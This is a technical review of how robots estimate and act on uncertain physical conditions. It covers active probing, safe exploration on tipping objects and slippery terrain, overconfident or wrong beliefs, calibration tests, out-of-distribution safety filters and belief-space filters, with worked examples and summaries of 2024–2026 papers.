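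A depth camera provides an initial set of weighted guesses, or particles. The robot can then lower the peg at various places and feel what it touches. For each place, a physics simulator predicts the contact that would result if each guess were true. The robot calculates how each predicted contact would change the weights, and the entropy of the new weights. Entropy is zero when one guess has all the weight and highest when all the guesses are equally likely. The robot lowers the peg at the place with the lowest expected entropy.

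To limit the force, the robot stops each dip when the measured force or torque reaches a threshold, or when the peg has moved a maximum distance. With a real arm, successful insertions rose from three in ten with the camera alone to five in ten with probing for a plain rectangular hole, and from three to six for a rectangle with teeth. If probing made no difference, a combined improvement this large would occur by chance about 10% of the time. The real trials compared probing only with not probing, so they don't show whether choosing dips by entropy was better than a simpler method. In simulation, choosing dips by entropy left slightly smaller position errors than probing at the most likely location for four of the five hole shapes.

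A probe can reduce entropy without helping the robot complete its task. For example, a plain rectangular peg fits equally well after half a turn, so a dip that distinguishes those two orientations doesn't help the robot insert it. After probing, the robot aims for the average of the particles, so if some remain at 0° and others at 90°, it aims for an angle that neither group supports.

### Testing a person's grip

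A robot that hands someone an object has to decide when to let go. An upward force on the object could mean that the person has a firm grip, or that their hand is only touching it from below. In *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover*, Li, Shao and Hsu (2026) have the robot move the object slightly up and down to tell these cases apart. A hand underneath resists only downward motion, while a firm grip resists motion in both directions.

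The robot fits one line to the person's force during upward motion and another during downward motion, and keeps a probability distribution over the two slopes. Ten times a second, it considers 11 target positions within 2 cm of its current one and chooses one mainly by how much it should reduce uncertainty. It lets go only when it is 99% confident that the person can support half the object's weight and resist a small force in either direction. It uses only about the last second of data, so it can change its assessment if the person's grip changes.

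A robot handed each of twelve blindfolded participants ten objects per method, from a collection of 30. With active sensing, the person had a firm grip at the moment of release in 97.5% of trials. This compares with 67.5% when the robot let go after feeling a force above 1 N, and 65.0% when it waited for the person to take most of the weight.

The robot holds the object throughout the test, so a wrong guess about the grip does no harm until the robot lets go. The main drawback is that testing takes time. Participants rated the system's usability at 63.5 out of 100, slightly below the 67.9 they gave the simple force threshold, and one complained that the system sometimes took too long to check.

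### Objects that look alike but tip differently

In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) consider a robot that has to push its way past containers on a table without tipping any of them too far. The containers look identical, but their masses range from 0.25 to 5 kg and their centres of mass differ. The same light push may slide a stable container but topple another.

The robot moves in 1 cm steps and measures how far each container tilts. For each container, it builds a Gaussian process, a model that predicts values at new points from nearby measurements and becomes less certain farther from them. The model uses the robot's position relative to the container, so earlier measurements remain useful after the container moves. The robot's danger score is based on the tilt and its distance from the container, and it normally continues only where a cautious upper estimate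 of this score is below a limit. It chooses measurements that may reveal a safe route to the other side.

Shinde and colleagues simulated 55 trials across 11 layouts, and counted a tilt of more than about 18° as a violation:

| Method | Reached the other side safely | Tipped a container too far |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring random variation in the motion | 36% | 51% |
| Allowing for it | 82% | 3.6% |
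| Allowing for more of it | 76% | 0% |

Allowing for random variation clearly helped, but the difference between 3.6% and 0% is only two trials, and the true violation rate for the version in the last row could still be around 5%. That version was also more likely to find no acceptable route. When the robot got stuck, all three versions gradually reduced their margin for uncertainty, down to 1.45 standard deviations, so they sometimes accepted more risk. Shinde and colleagues also demonstrated the method with a real arm and snack cans in two layouts, which shows that it can work on hardware but not how often it fails.

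### Ground that may give way

Small steps are useful when danger increases gradually, as it does when a can begins to tilt. Ground can fail with less warning. The Mars rover Spirit got stuck where weak material lay beneath a surface that looked harmless. A legged robot can measure how strongly the ground resists each foot, but only after it has chosen where to step.

In *Proprioceptive Safe Active Navigation and Exploration for Planetary Environments*, Jiang, Qian and Liu (2026) convert the resistance at each footstep into a predicted slip ratio, which measures how much forward motion the robot loses to slipping. A Gaussian process extends these predictions to nearby ground. The robot may enter an area only if the upper estimate of the slip ratio there is at most 0.5. It then explores along the boundary of the approved area, favouring places that are likely to enlarge that area and are close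 to a short route to the goal.

This method assumes that slip can't change by more than 2 per metre. If the upper estimate at one point is 0.3, the robot can approve ground up to 10 cm away, where slip could reach 0.5 at most. In simulations based on field measurements of artificial lunar soil, robots using this rule had no safety violations, even in an environment with abrupt changes in the ground. But Jiang and colleagues set the limit of 2 per metre from the true slip values in the simulator. A robot on unfamiliar ground wouldn't have those values, and a limit that was too high would keep it close to its starting point.

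Choosing how hard to press is more difficult on ground that can collapse. A thin crust may hold under a light press but break under the robot's full weight, so a gentle test can miss the danger, much as MBA's nudge missed a drawer that jammed later. The robot can press harder while its other feet support it, but it needs enough support to recover if the crust breaks.

### Tests with a stated error rate

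*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Contexts* (Baumann and Schön, 2024) shows how a test can come with a statistical guarantee. Its example is a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings from the end of a rotating arm and has to balance upright. The rod can carry one of several weights, and a controller that is safe with one may be unsafe with another, so the system identifies the weight before choosing how to act. It classifies the weight from camera images, with a mathematical bound on the classification error. The paper also proposes a way to identify the weight through experiments.

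The guarantee is frequentist, meaning it concerns how often the method would be wrong if repeated many times. Unlike a posterior, this error rate doesn't require a prior, but it still depends on assumptions about the data.

The floor robot could use the same idea. Suppose it brakes hard enough to slide on any floor, so its true deceleration is about 2 m/s² if μ is 0.2 and 7.8 m/s² if μ is 0.8. Its sensor is poor, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 m/s². If the robot treats any reading above 4.9 m/s² as a dry floor, it will be wrong 16% of the time on either floor, however common wet floors are. With that error rate, the original costs and a 10% chance of a wet floor, testing first costs 3.3, so the robot should go slowly instead.

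Averaging four independent readings from the same stop reduces the error rate to 2.5% and the loss to 1.6. The robot can also improve a single-reading test by raising the threshold to 6.9 m/s². It then mistakes a wet floor for a dry one only 5% of the time, but gives a false alarm on 38% of dry floors. Because each false alarm adds little loss, the total falls to 2.8, which makes the test barely worthwhile. More readings help only if their errors are independent and the test gives different results for the two conditions. Some conditions feel the same however the robot touches them.

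## What happens when the belief is wrong?

The controllers described so far slow down, keep wider margins or run a test when their belief about θ is wide. A belief that is narrow and wrong triggers none of these protections. Suppose the floor robot's posterior for μ is centred on 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.02, but the floor is wet and μ is really 0.2. Even if the robot plans for friction two standard deviations below the mean, it drives at 2.64 m/s half a metre from the wall and, despite braking, hits it at 2.2 m/s. It doesn't tap the brakes beforehand to test the floor, because it calculates that the test would provide almost no new information.

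A wrong belief can be worse than no information, as Mabrok found in *Open-World Law-to-Action* (2026). A simulated robot had to open kitchen doors and drawers with hidden stops. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, estimated how far each one would open and gave a standard deviation. The robot set its speed so that, according to this belief, it had at most a 1% chance of hitting the stop too fast. For example, if the estimate for a door is 90° with a standard deviation of 17°, the robot can move quickly until the door is close to 50°. If the door really stops at 40°, the robot slams it into the stop.

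The robot completed 57 of 114 tasks when it used the model's standard deviations. It completed 80 when it ignored the model's numbers, and 91 when it kept the guesses but widened each standard deviation to at least half the guess. Mabrok chose the widening rule using these kitchens, but the success rate was about the same in new ones, where the robot completed 94 of 117 tasks.

A belief can become narrow and wrong because the model leaves out the true explanation, θ has changed, the inference method underestimates uncertainty, or a learned model is used in conditions unlike its training data.

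### Explanations the model leaves out

Bayes' rule can only move probability between the hypotheses it starts with. Suppose resampling has left the floor robot's particle filter with two equally weighted guesses for the friction coefficient, 0.5 and 0.65. The robot then brakes hard on a wet floor and measures 2 m/s², with a sensor whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 m/s². The filter now gives 0.5 a weight of 99.5%, even though that guess predicted 4.9 m/s², almost three standard deviations from the reading. The mismatch is lost when the filter rescales the weights to add up to 1. A simple safeguard is to check, before rescaling, whether even the best guess fits the reading. A belief set has this check built in, because it becomes empty when none of its hypotheses fit.

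The check fails when a wrong model fits the data well. Mabrok gives the example of a drawer that the robot has to lift before pulling it out. Suppose the drawer weighs 10 N and friction resists its motion with 4 N. Lifting it slowly takes 14 N, but a model with no weight and 14 N of friction fits the lifting data equally well. Mabrok's method chooses the model with fewer terms when two fit equally well, so it leaves out the weight. To lower the drawer slowly, the robot should hold it up with 6 N. With the friction-only model, it instead pushes down with 14 N. The error is 20 N, exactly twice the weight, and the drawer drops.

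The robot can correct this by reducing its force until the drawer just starts to sink, which happens at 6 N. The average of 14 N and 6 N is the weight, and half their difference is the friction. When the robot started from the vision-language model's guesses, this test raised successes from 272 to 290 out of 320 on parts that move in two ways.

Mabrok also limits the starting probability of each physical effect, such as a spring or a damper, to between 5% and 95%, so that the vision-language model's guesses cannot rule anything out. Evidence that favours the truth by a factor of 19 can then overturn any single wrong claim. For a soft-close door, the model gave the damper a probability of 45%. A robot that kept only effects rated at 50% or more left out the damper and completed 73 of 80 tasks, while the robot with the limits completed all 80. Across five kinds of object, however, the limits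 made little difference.

When the robot can't open a drawer, the missing explanation may be an object that it hasn't seen. Mabrok's robot considers four kinds of explanation: the drawer is free, it has jammed, a part the robot knows about is locking it, or something unseen is locking it. "Jammed" and "locked by something unseen" both predict that pulling will fail, and that turning every known knob first won't help. Each failed attempt therefore multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, and their ratio never changes:

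P(unseen | attempts) / P(jammed | attempts) = P(unseen) / P(jammed).

Mabrok starts with a 20.4% probability that something unseen is locking the drawer and a 4% probability that the drawer has jammed, partly because the vision-language model had missed the releasing part in 26 of 65 locks. Once the robot has ruled out the other explanations, it puts the chance of something unseen at 84%, whether it has pulled ten times or a thousand. If it couldn't consider an unseen cause, it would become almost certain that the drawer had jammed.

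Only looking can change the ratio. In the simulated kitchens, one more picture had a 28% chance of revealing the missing part, so it would take ten pictures with nothing new to bring the 84% below 20%. Another look is worthwhile if

0.28 × 0.87 × P(unseen) > 0.05.

The 0.87 is the chance of finishing the task once the robot knows about the part, and the 0.05 is the penalty for looking. Looking is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of "unseen" is above about 20.5%. That probability starts just below the threshold, and one failed pull raises it to 37%.

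In 20 new scenes, 27 drawers needed a lifting motion, and the vision-language model (Claude Opus 5.5) missed it in all of them. After a failed pull, a closer picture revealed it every time. These second looks raised the number of successes from 284 to 329 out of 366. They were less useful in kitchens, where the missing part could be anywhere. There the robot completed 199 of 242 tasks when answers took 2 s and 177 when they took 10 s. With only one free look, it completed 188. All these tests were in simulation, and the kitchen differences were not statistically significant when Mabrok counted whole kitchens instead of tasks.

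A failed pull is evidence of a lock only if the force reached the drawer. In Mabrok's first tests with a simulated arm, the gripper sometimes slipped, and the robot concluded that free doors had jammed. The revised version gives a failed attempt less weight when the wrist sensor shows that little force arrived.

"Something unseen is locking it" makes a clear prediction, which isn't true of every missing physical effect. Yu and Liu (2026), in *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation*, add a general correction to the simulator:

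real next state = simulated next state + residual + noise.

NFC infers a distribution over both the simulator's parameters and the residual, which also covers errors in the robot's map of the terrain. It then retrains the robot's policy on samples from that distribution. A real wheeled robot with a broken axle, driving over snow, mud and wet grass, succeeded in 19 of 27 runs (70%) with the residual and 14 of 27 (52%) without it. That difference could be chance, but the residual also improved performance in all ten simulated settings. NFC learns residuals from simulated examples, so it can represent only the kinds of error that its designers included.

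### A floor that changes

A long record of good data becomes a problem when θ changes. After a thousand hard-braking readings on a dry floor, the floor robot estimates μ at 0.80 with a standard deviation of about 0.003. If the floor then becomes wet, ten new readings lower the average only to 0.79.

A forgetting factor λ, a number slightly below 1, reduces the weight of old readings each time a new one arrives. If m is the estimated deceleration, z the new reading and n the number of readings that the estimate is worth, the update is

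n(t+1) = λn(t) + 1

m(t+1) = [λn(t)m(t) + z(t+1)] / n(t+1).

With λ = 1, this is the ordinary average. With λ = 0.9, n levels off at 10, so the standard deviation of the robot's belief about μ never falls below about 0.03, but the estimate drops to 0.41 after ten wet readings and to 0.27 after twenty.

The belief is still dangerous during this transition. After ten wet readings it is centred on 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.03, although μ is 0.2. Forgetting removes data by age, whether or not they disagree with new data. Even when nothing has changed, it can remove the only record of a rare hazard. This may have contributed to the decline of Kwon, Moeini and colleagues' navigation policies over long runs.

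A belief set can grow again in a similar way. If μ can change by at most 0.01 per second, the controller extends both ends of the set by 0.01 for every second without informative data. After ten such seconds, a set of 0.51 to 0.71 becomes 0.41 to 0.80 (the designers' upper limit), and the speed limit falls from 2.24 to 2.01 m/s. After another 21 seconds, the speed limit is back to 1.40 m/s. The set is guaranteed to contain μ only if the assumed rate of change is correct. A puddle can change μ by 0.6 in one step, and a robot that has to allow for puddles everywhere can drive faster than 1.40 m/s only if it slows for each one.

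A robot can also detect the change and start again. NFC uses a trained classifier to compare the latest two seconds of motion with a reference recording. If they differ too much, it infers a new posterior from those two seconds alone. In simulation, the classifier missed a few percent of faults on flat ground and one in five on rough ground. It detected the fault in all 2,160 recordings from the real robot with the broken axle. On rough ground, the robot succeeded in 70% of runs with NFC and 26% when it retrained its policy directly on its own driving data. With 27 runs each, a gap this large would arise by chance well under 1% of the time.

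However, the axle was broken in every run of the real test, so the test doesn't measure how often a healthy robot would trigger a false alarm or show what happens when an axle breaks while driving. At 2 m/s, the floor robot would travel 4 m while NFC collected its two seconds of data.

A controller can also become more careful as soon as an observation is unlikely under its model. *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (Nuchkrua and Boonto, 2026) measures surprise as −log p, where p is the probability density that the model gave to the new observation. The controller tightens its constraints in proportion to the surprise, but only after the surprising observation. It also limits how far the model can change in one update, which prevents one odd reading from overturning the model but slows the response to a real change.

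Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes acting earlier. One network turns recent motion into a code for the current context, and another forecasts the code ten updates ahead. The distance A between the two codes is the predicted change. The system compares it with C, a measure of how large a change the policy can handle, which comes from earlier changes after which the policy's rate of safety violations fell to an acceptable level in time. If A is greater than C, the system lowers the highest predicted risk it will accept:

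risk limit = τ₀ − k(A/C − 1).

For example, if the usual limit τ₀ is 0.5, k is 0.2 and A is 1.5 times C, the limit falls to 0.4. A shield replaces any action above the limit with the least risky acceptable one, or with a cautious fallback if no action is acceptable. The policy can also receive a penalty for risky actions during training whenever A exceeds C.

Tomashevskiy tested this on a simulated car merging into traffic that kept changing in density, speed and aggressiveness. The table gives the average fraction of steps with a violation over ten random seeds:

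| Method | First 1,000 steps after a change | Worst 1,000 steps | Steps 3,000–5,000 after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.9% | 8.4% | 7.0% |
| Training penalty only | 5.6% | 4.2% | 6.0% |
| Shield only | 5.1% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Both | 4.4% | 5.4% | 4.0% |

The shield clearly reduced violations. Adding the training penalty may have helped in the first 1,000 steps, but the confidence intervals overlap, and the shield alone did better on the other two measures.

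The test provides little evidence about the moments after a change. In the main experiment, the traffic had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so a window of 1,000 steps contained about 500 further changes. This probably explains why the first and last columns are almost the same without protection. The comparison also lacks a shield with a fixed risk limit, so it doesn't show whether forecasting helped. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the evaluation doesn't fully analyze how well the car drove, and a car can reduce violations by driving too cautiously.

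Forecasting a change also requires some sign of it beforehand. Traffic may get heavier gradually, but nothing in the floor robot's motion on dry rubber indicates a puddle ahead. And because C is based only on changes that the policy recovered from, it excludes changes of the same size that the policy did not recover from.

### Checking the stated confidence

Even with the right model and a fixed θ, the computed posterior can be too narrow. Many physics simulators can't calculate the probability of an observation given θ, which Bayes' rule requires. Neural posterior estimation avoids this calculation by training a network on simulated pairs of parameters and data to turn data directly into a distribution over θ. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes several recent uses of the method in robotics. But with too few simulations, the network can overfit and become overconfident. *Towards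 Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) recounts earlier findings that common algorithms have this problem unless their users take special care.

A coverage test checks whether a method's stated confidence matches its results. If the method is calibrated, its 90% intervals contain the true value in 90% of cases. *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) describes such a test on a damped oscillator, similar to the earlier mass on a spring. In each of 200 cases, the test draws true parameters from the prior and simulates data from them. The network then produces 1,000 posterior samples, and the test records where the true value ranks among them. If the posterior is calibrated, every rank is equally likely. The network was slightly overconfident.

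The pattern of ranks can also show what is wrong with the posterior. According to *Amortized Posteriors for Estimation of Material Constitutive Parameters from Multimodal Measurements* (2026), too many very high and very low ranks mean the posterior is too narrow, too many in the middle mean it is too wide, and ranks skewed to one side mean it is biased.

A method can pass a coverage test and still be unsafe, because coverage is an average over the prior. Suppose a method's 90% interval for μ always contains the true value on a dry floor and never does on a wet one. If the floor is wet one day in ten, the method has 90% coverage. The test also uses simulated data, so it checks the inference but not the simulator. And a method that ignores the data and always returns the prior has perfect coverage, so researchers need to measure accuracy as well. Instead of testing coverage, Yu and Liu score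 NFC by the average log density it gives to the true parameters, which is useful for ranking methods but doesn't show whether its 90% intervals are right 90% of the time.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) measured coverage for a learned model of robot motion, not for a posterior over physical parameters. The model, RWM-U, predicts the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and uses the disagreement among its five predictors as a measure of uncertainty. This measure was good at identifying which predictions were likely to be wrong. At 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. But only 4.6% of errors were within one standard deviation, when the figure should be 68%. If the errors followed a bell curve, the stated uncertainty would be about 17 times too small.

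Coverage is low partly because all five predictors start each step from their shared average, which keeps their predictions from diverging as errors accumulate. Letting each one continue from its own predictions raised coverage to 33%. The predictors also share most of their network, which limits how much their predictions can differ.

Each predictor also outputs its own standard deviation σ, which should capture random noise, but training pushes it towards zero. The training loss is the squared error of a random sample from the prediction. If the predicted mean is m and the true value is y, the expected loss is

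(y − m)² + σ².

The second term is smallest when σ is zero, no matter how noisy the robot's motion is. The usual loss for a bell curve avoids this by penalising a σ that is too small relative to the errors.

RWM-U uses the disagreement only to discourage a policy from relying on doubtful predictions, and its developers don't claim that it gives calibrated intervals. Ranking predictions well by uncertainty may be enough for that purpose, but a controller that keeps two standard deviations from a wall needs the intervals to be calibrated. Rescaling the disagreement separately for each forecast length corrected the released model's coverage at one standard deviation but not at two, which matters more for safety. Singh tested one robot, one gait and 200 seconds of data, and didn't train a policy to see how much the error matters.

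*Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (Laplante, Hikida and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural posterior for the worst case among data distributions close to the simulated one. This improved coverage on standard test problems, particularly with few simulations. The method helps with overfitting, but if a robot's simulator leaves out worn brakes, the robot would still have the wrong model.

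### Conditions unlike the training data

A learned model can wrongly predict that a dangerous action is safe. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) give the example of a simulated car and a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a code and predicts how the code will change. The training data never showed the car entering one of the forbidden areas. When the model simulated the car driving in, it predicted that the car would suddenly reappear somewhere safe. A safety filter based on that prediction would let the car continue.

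Their filter, UNISafe, treats the model's uncertainty as part of the state. A separate group of networks predicts the next code, each giving a bell curve. UNISafe measures how much these curves disagree, after removing the randomness that every network already expects. If z is the code, u the disagreement and ε a threshold, the safety margin is

margin = min{ margin for known failures at z, κ(ε − u) },

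where κ is a positive scaling constant. The margin becomes negative if the robot reaches a known failure or if u exceeds ε, so entering unfamiliar territory counts as a failure in the same way as knocking something over. UNISafe then learns which states will lead to a negative margin whatever the robot does. It switches to a fallback policy before the robot reaches them.

UNISafe uses conformal prediction to set the threshold, ε, from recordings that the networks did not train on. For each recording, it finds a level of disagreement that only a small fraction of the steps exceed. It then sets ε high enough to cover a chosen share of these levels, such as 95%. The shield of Kwon, Topcu and colleagues uses past prediction errors in much the same way. In the car test, raising ε by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised from 95% to 43%.

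In a larger simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without the top one falling off. The results over 1,000 starting positions were:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe without separating out expected randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% |

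UNISafe reduced failures by a third compared with the filter for known failures, but it intervened 38% of the time instead of 7%, and most of the avoided failures became unfinished attempts. In the last row, the robot had slightly fewer failures but often stopped for ordinary randomness that posed no danger.

Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real Franka arm playing Jenga, in which players remove blocks from a tower without toppling it. They replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, and UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the filter for known failures. Because all 50 sequences had ended in failure, this comparison doesn't show how often UNISafe would interrupt good play. In a separate demonstration, a person controlling the arm could still tilt and remove blocks carefully.

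*ATOM-CBF* (2026) applies a similar idea to perception by widening the safety margin when sensor data look unfamiliar. In simulations of a car with a laser scanner and a four-legged robot with a camera, it kept both safe.

UNISafe's conformal guarantee covers only false alarms. If a new run comes from the same conditions as the recordings, there is at least a 95% chance that u will stay below ε for nearly all of it. The guarantee gives no estimate of how many dangerous situations will push u above ε, because the recordings contain no examples of unfamiliar conditions. If conditions change, the false-alarm rate can change too. New lighting might raise u everywhere and make the robot stop constantly, even though the blocks are as safe to move as before.

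Hidden physical changes cause the opposite problem. Suppose a block looks like the ones in training but is much heavier. The images and actions are familiar, so the networks can all make the same wrong prediction and u can stay low. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a familiar situation doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, and they assume that no unknown disturbances appear during operation. The networks' disagreement may rise once the block moves in an unfamiliar way, but the tower may already be falling by then.

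## In what form can the uncertainty be put to use?

Even an accurate belief is useful only if a controller, a learned policy or a person can act on it. A full distribution is usually too large to plan with at control rates. For example, the CVaR controller for stowing boxes needed 1.2 s to plan with only 16 values of θ, but it had 50 ms. Compressing the belief into one number, such as its variance, is an easy alternative, but it leaves out which quantity is unknown and whether that quantity matters for what the robot is about to do.

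### Two beliefs with the same score

Suppose the floor robot, which has a top speed of 2.80 m/s, is crossing a large, empty hall carrying a closed crate. The crate has a 90% chance of being light and a 10% chance of being heavy. Later, the robot is half a metre from a wall, on a floor with a 90% chance of being dry and a 10% chance of being wet. The two beliefs have the same entropy, and if the controller rescales payload and friction so that each runs from 0 to 1, both also have a standard deviation of 0.3.

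In the hall, the robot can drive at 2.80 m/s whatever the crate weighs. Near the wall, it can drive at no more than 1.40 m/s if it must be able to stop on either floor. A controller that receives only the score has to treat the two situations alike, so no threshold gives the right speed in both. If it slows down at scores above 0.2, the robot crosses the hall at half speed unnecessarily. If it slows down only above 0.4, the robot drives at the wall at full speed and crashes whenever the floor is wet.

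Uncertainty about friction doesn't always matter. From 2.80 m/s, the robot stops in 0.5 m on a dry floor and 2.0 m on a wet one, so with more than 2 m of clear floor ahead it can safely ignore the difference. A score of how much an action's consequences vary across the belief would be more useful than a score of how uncertain the friction is.

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a number. For each action a, L_α(a) is a cautious prediction of the smallest safety margin during the motion. The real margin should fall below it in at most a fraction α of test runs. The robot chooses an action for which L_α(a) is positive, or switches to a fallback its designers have defined. With α at 5%, L_α for driving at the wall at 2.80 m/s is 0.5 − 2.0 = −1.5 m, so the robot has to slow down. In the hall, the unknown weight of the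 crate barely changes L_α.

This position paper reports no experiments. The rule is a chance constraint in another form, so like other chance constraints, it does not account for how bad the worst cases are.

### Ways to pass on a belief

The main options differ in what they keep, what they lose and how much computation they need:

| Form | Keeps | Loses | Computation during operation |
|---|---|---|---|
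| Wider margin | The size of a possible error | Which parameter is unknown | Little more than a single plan |
| Short list of scenarios | Combinations, such as a wet floor with worn brakes | Cases between and beyond those on the list | One simulation per scenario for each plan |
| Risk level | How much weight to give bad outcomes | What could cause them | Little by itself, but it needs a predicted range of outcomes |
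| Belief as an extra state | The probability of each hypothesis, and how it may change | Hypotheses outside the list | Little, after long training |
| Menu of actions | Differences that change the choice | Fine adjustments, such as speed | One estimate per action |
| Message to an operator | Whatever the words describe | Detail and time | Little for the robot, but seconds for the person |

A wider margin is the simplest form to use, but it should depend on the planned action, because a fixed margin can be badly wrong. At 2.80 m/s, the floor robot needs 1.5 m more to stop on a wet floor than on a dry one. Half a metre from the wall, it could safely drive at 1.40 m/s, because at that speed a wet floor adds less than 0.4 m. If the controller added 1.5 m to every stopping distance, this robot could not move at all.

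Scenarios avoid this problem because the controller simulates each plan under each case, but the cases are hard to choose. Four unknown parameters with three possible values each give 81 combinations, and if the designers keep only five, the controller has no protection against the other 76.

A risk level can't replace a belief because it has to be applied to some distribution of outcomes. For example, raising Han and Feng's risk level made the controller more cautious without making it consider other values of the hidden code. Choosing from a menu like the one for doors and drawers (look, nudge, act or decline) requires a much less detailed belief, because the belief matters only when it changes which option is best. A menu suits decisions the robot makes every few seconds better than continuous control of its speed.

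### The belief as an extra state

A safety filter can keep much more of the belief by treating it as part of the state. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) studies such a filter for a simulated car approaching a person crossing the road. The uncertainty is over whether the person is on foot or riding a Segway, and which of nine places they are heading for.

An ordinary filter for this situation calculates the smallest safety margin that the car can guarantee whatever the person does:

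V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over a of V(f(x, u, a)) }.

Here g(x) is the present margin, u is the car's action and a is the person's. The filter allows an action if V stays above a threshold δ afterwards, and otherwise switches to a fallback policy. The filter can be very restrictive because it has to account for every action that any kind of person could take.

The belief-space filter, which Hu and colleagues introduced in earlier work, adds the belief b to the physical state x:

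V(z) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over a in A(z) of V(F(z, u, a)) }, where z = (x, b).

The function F gives the next physical state and the next belief, which it updates by Bayes' rule. The set A(z) contains every action available to any type of person whose probability is still at or above a threshold, which is 20% for the choice between walking and riding a Segway. In the model, people on foot can move at about 2 m/s and Segway riders at about 8 m/s. Once the probability of a Segway falls below 20%, the filter no longer has to account for the higher speed.

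A filter that recalculated its limits after each belief update would benefit from that change too. The belief-space filter also includes future updates in its calculation. Someone who is going to cross the road has to start moving towards the other side, and the car will observe this and revise its belief. The filter can therefore let the car continue now if the evidence will arrive early enough for it to respond.

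The combined state has 18 numbers: five for the car, two for the person and 11 for the belief. Exact calculation on a grid is impractical above about seven, so Hu trained a neural network to approximate V. The simulated person followed a policy trained to make the car fail. In 1,000 trials, the results were:

| Filter | Safe | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Physical state only | 77.7% | 37.6% |
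| Physical state and belief | 94.3% | 99.8% |

These improvements are large, but the theory alone can't account for the difference in safety. An exact worst-case filter would never fail from a state it had correctly classified as safe, so the 77.7% must partly reflect errors in the network or starting positions that were already unsafe.

### What Hu verifies

The filter's original guarantee holds only if the person's real action always lies in A(z). The action can fall outside A(z) if the belief changes too slowly, or if the designers underestimated what a type of person can do. The network approximating V can also be wrong. Hu therefore tests the complete system in simulation and calculates a bound on its failure rate.

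The basic test draws N starting states from the region that the filter classifies as safe, and counts the k runs that end in failure. It then finds a failure rate p for which

Σ C(N, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.00001, with i running from 0 to k.

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true rate were p. With 438 failures in 20,000 runs, Hu could certify that at least 97.34% of such runs are safe.

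Most of the failures involved a wrong belief. The person's action fell outside A(z) in 475 runs, and 338 of those runs were unsafe. Of the remaining 19,525 runs, 100 were unsafe, about 0.5%. Raising δ would make the filter safer by shrinking its safe region everywhere, including where its beliefs are reliable. Hu instead trained a separate classifier to predict from the starting state whether the inference would fail, and excluded the states where it predicted failure.

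The classifier rejected about 4.7% of starting states. This raised the certified safety rate to 99.21%, based on 107 failures in 20,000 new runs from the remaining region. The basic method had to reject many more starting states to reach the same certified rate. When the classifier rejects a state, the car can hand control back to a human driver or use a more conservative filter.

A rate of 99.21% allows about one failure in 127 encounters. The figure applies to ten-second simulations against one adversarial policy. Most real pedestrians would be less hostile, but the guarantee doesn't cover a different distribution of behaviour. It also assumes that using the filter doesn't change that distribution, although real people respond to how a car moves.

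### From pedestrians to friction

The uncertainty in Hu's work is entirely about human behaviour, and the filter's model of the car contains no unknown mass, friction or damage. Designers could replace "pedestrian" and "Segway rider" with "dry" and "wet". But anticipating future evidence makes a filter less restrictive only if that evidence will change the safe response.

This is true of the walking robot with a heavy bag on an unknown side. No single lean is safe whichever side the bag is on, but a small step could reveal the side in time for the robot to lean correctly. A filter with a fixed belief might forbid that step, while a belief-space filter could allow it. The same isn't true of the floor robot driving straight at a wall, which should brake fully whatever μ is.

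Evidence about physical conditions also depends more on what the robot does. A car can learn something about a person just by watching them walk, but the floor robot has to brake hard to learn μ. The adversary in Hu's simulation learned to move in ways that kept the car uncertain, and gentle driving likewise keeps the floor robot uncertain about μ.

Hu's filter lets the simulated person choose any action in A(z) at each step, even if those actions belong to different types. For a constant friction coefficient μ, the same calculation would let μ change at every step, which is more cautious than necessary. The number of hypotheses could also be a problem, since a belief over four unknown parameters with five possible values each would contain 625 probabilities if the robot had to track how the parameters depend on one another.

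### The Compound Uncertainty Coefficient

Banerjee and Goan (2026), in *Breaking the Epistemic Trap*, propose a much smaller summary. Suppose a robot with a loose wheel appears to be to the left of its predicted position. Its position estimate may be wrong, or its wheels may be faulty. The robot can't easily diagnose the wheel unless it knows its own position, which it can't predict without knowing the wheel's condition.

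Their Compound Uncertainty Coefficient, written κ, is meant to measure this connection. Its ideal form is the mutual information between the state s and the hidden parameters θ:

κ = I(s; θ) = H(s) + H(θ) − H(s, θ).

H is entropy under the current belief. Mutual information is zero if learning the state would reveal nothing about the parameters, and high if it would reveal a lot. Banerjee and Goan propose that a robot should work normally when κ is low. As κ rises, the robot should tighten its safety constraints and give more weight to gathering information. When κ is very high, it should stop its task and run diagnostic movements, such as shifting its weight to find the loose wheel.

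They tested the underlying problem on Walker2D, a standard simulation of a two-legged robot. In one severe setting, hiding some sensor readings reduced performance by 19% and changing the dynamics reduced it by 27%. Doing both reduced it by 77%, much more than the 46% sum of the separate losses. This is a good reason to test sensor and physical faults together, but the combined loss exceeded the sum by more than 5% of normal performance in only about 13% of the 120 settings. This happened in 23% of the settings with delayed actions and 9% of those without.

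The extra loss doesn't by itself show that the robot was confusing its state with its dynamics. A walking robot may tolerate either fault alone but lose its balance when both occur. Performance would then collapse in the same way even if the robot diagnosed each fault perfectly.

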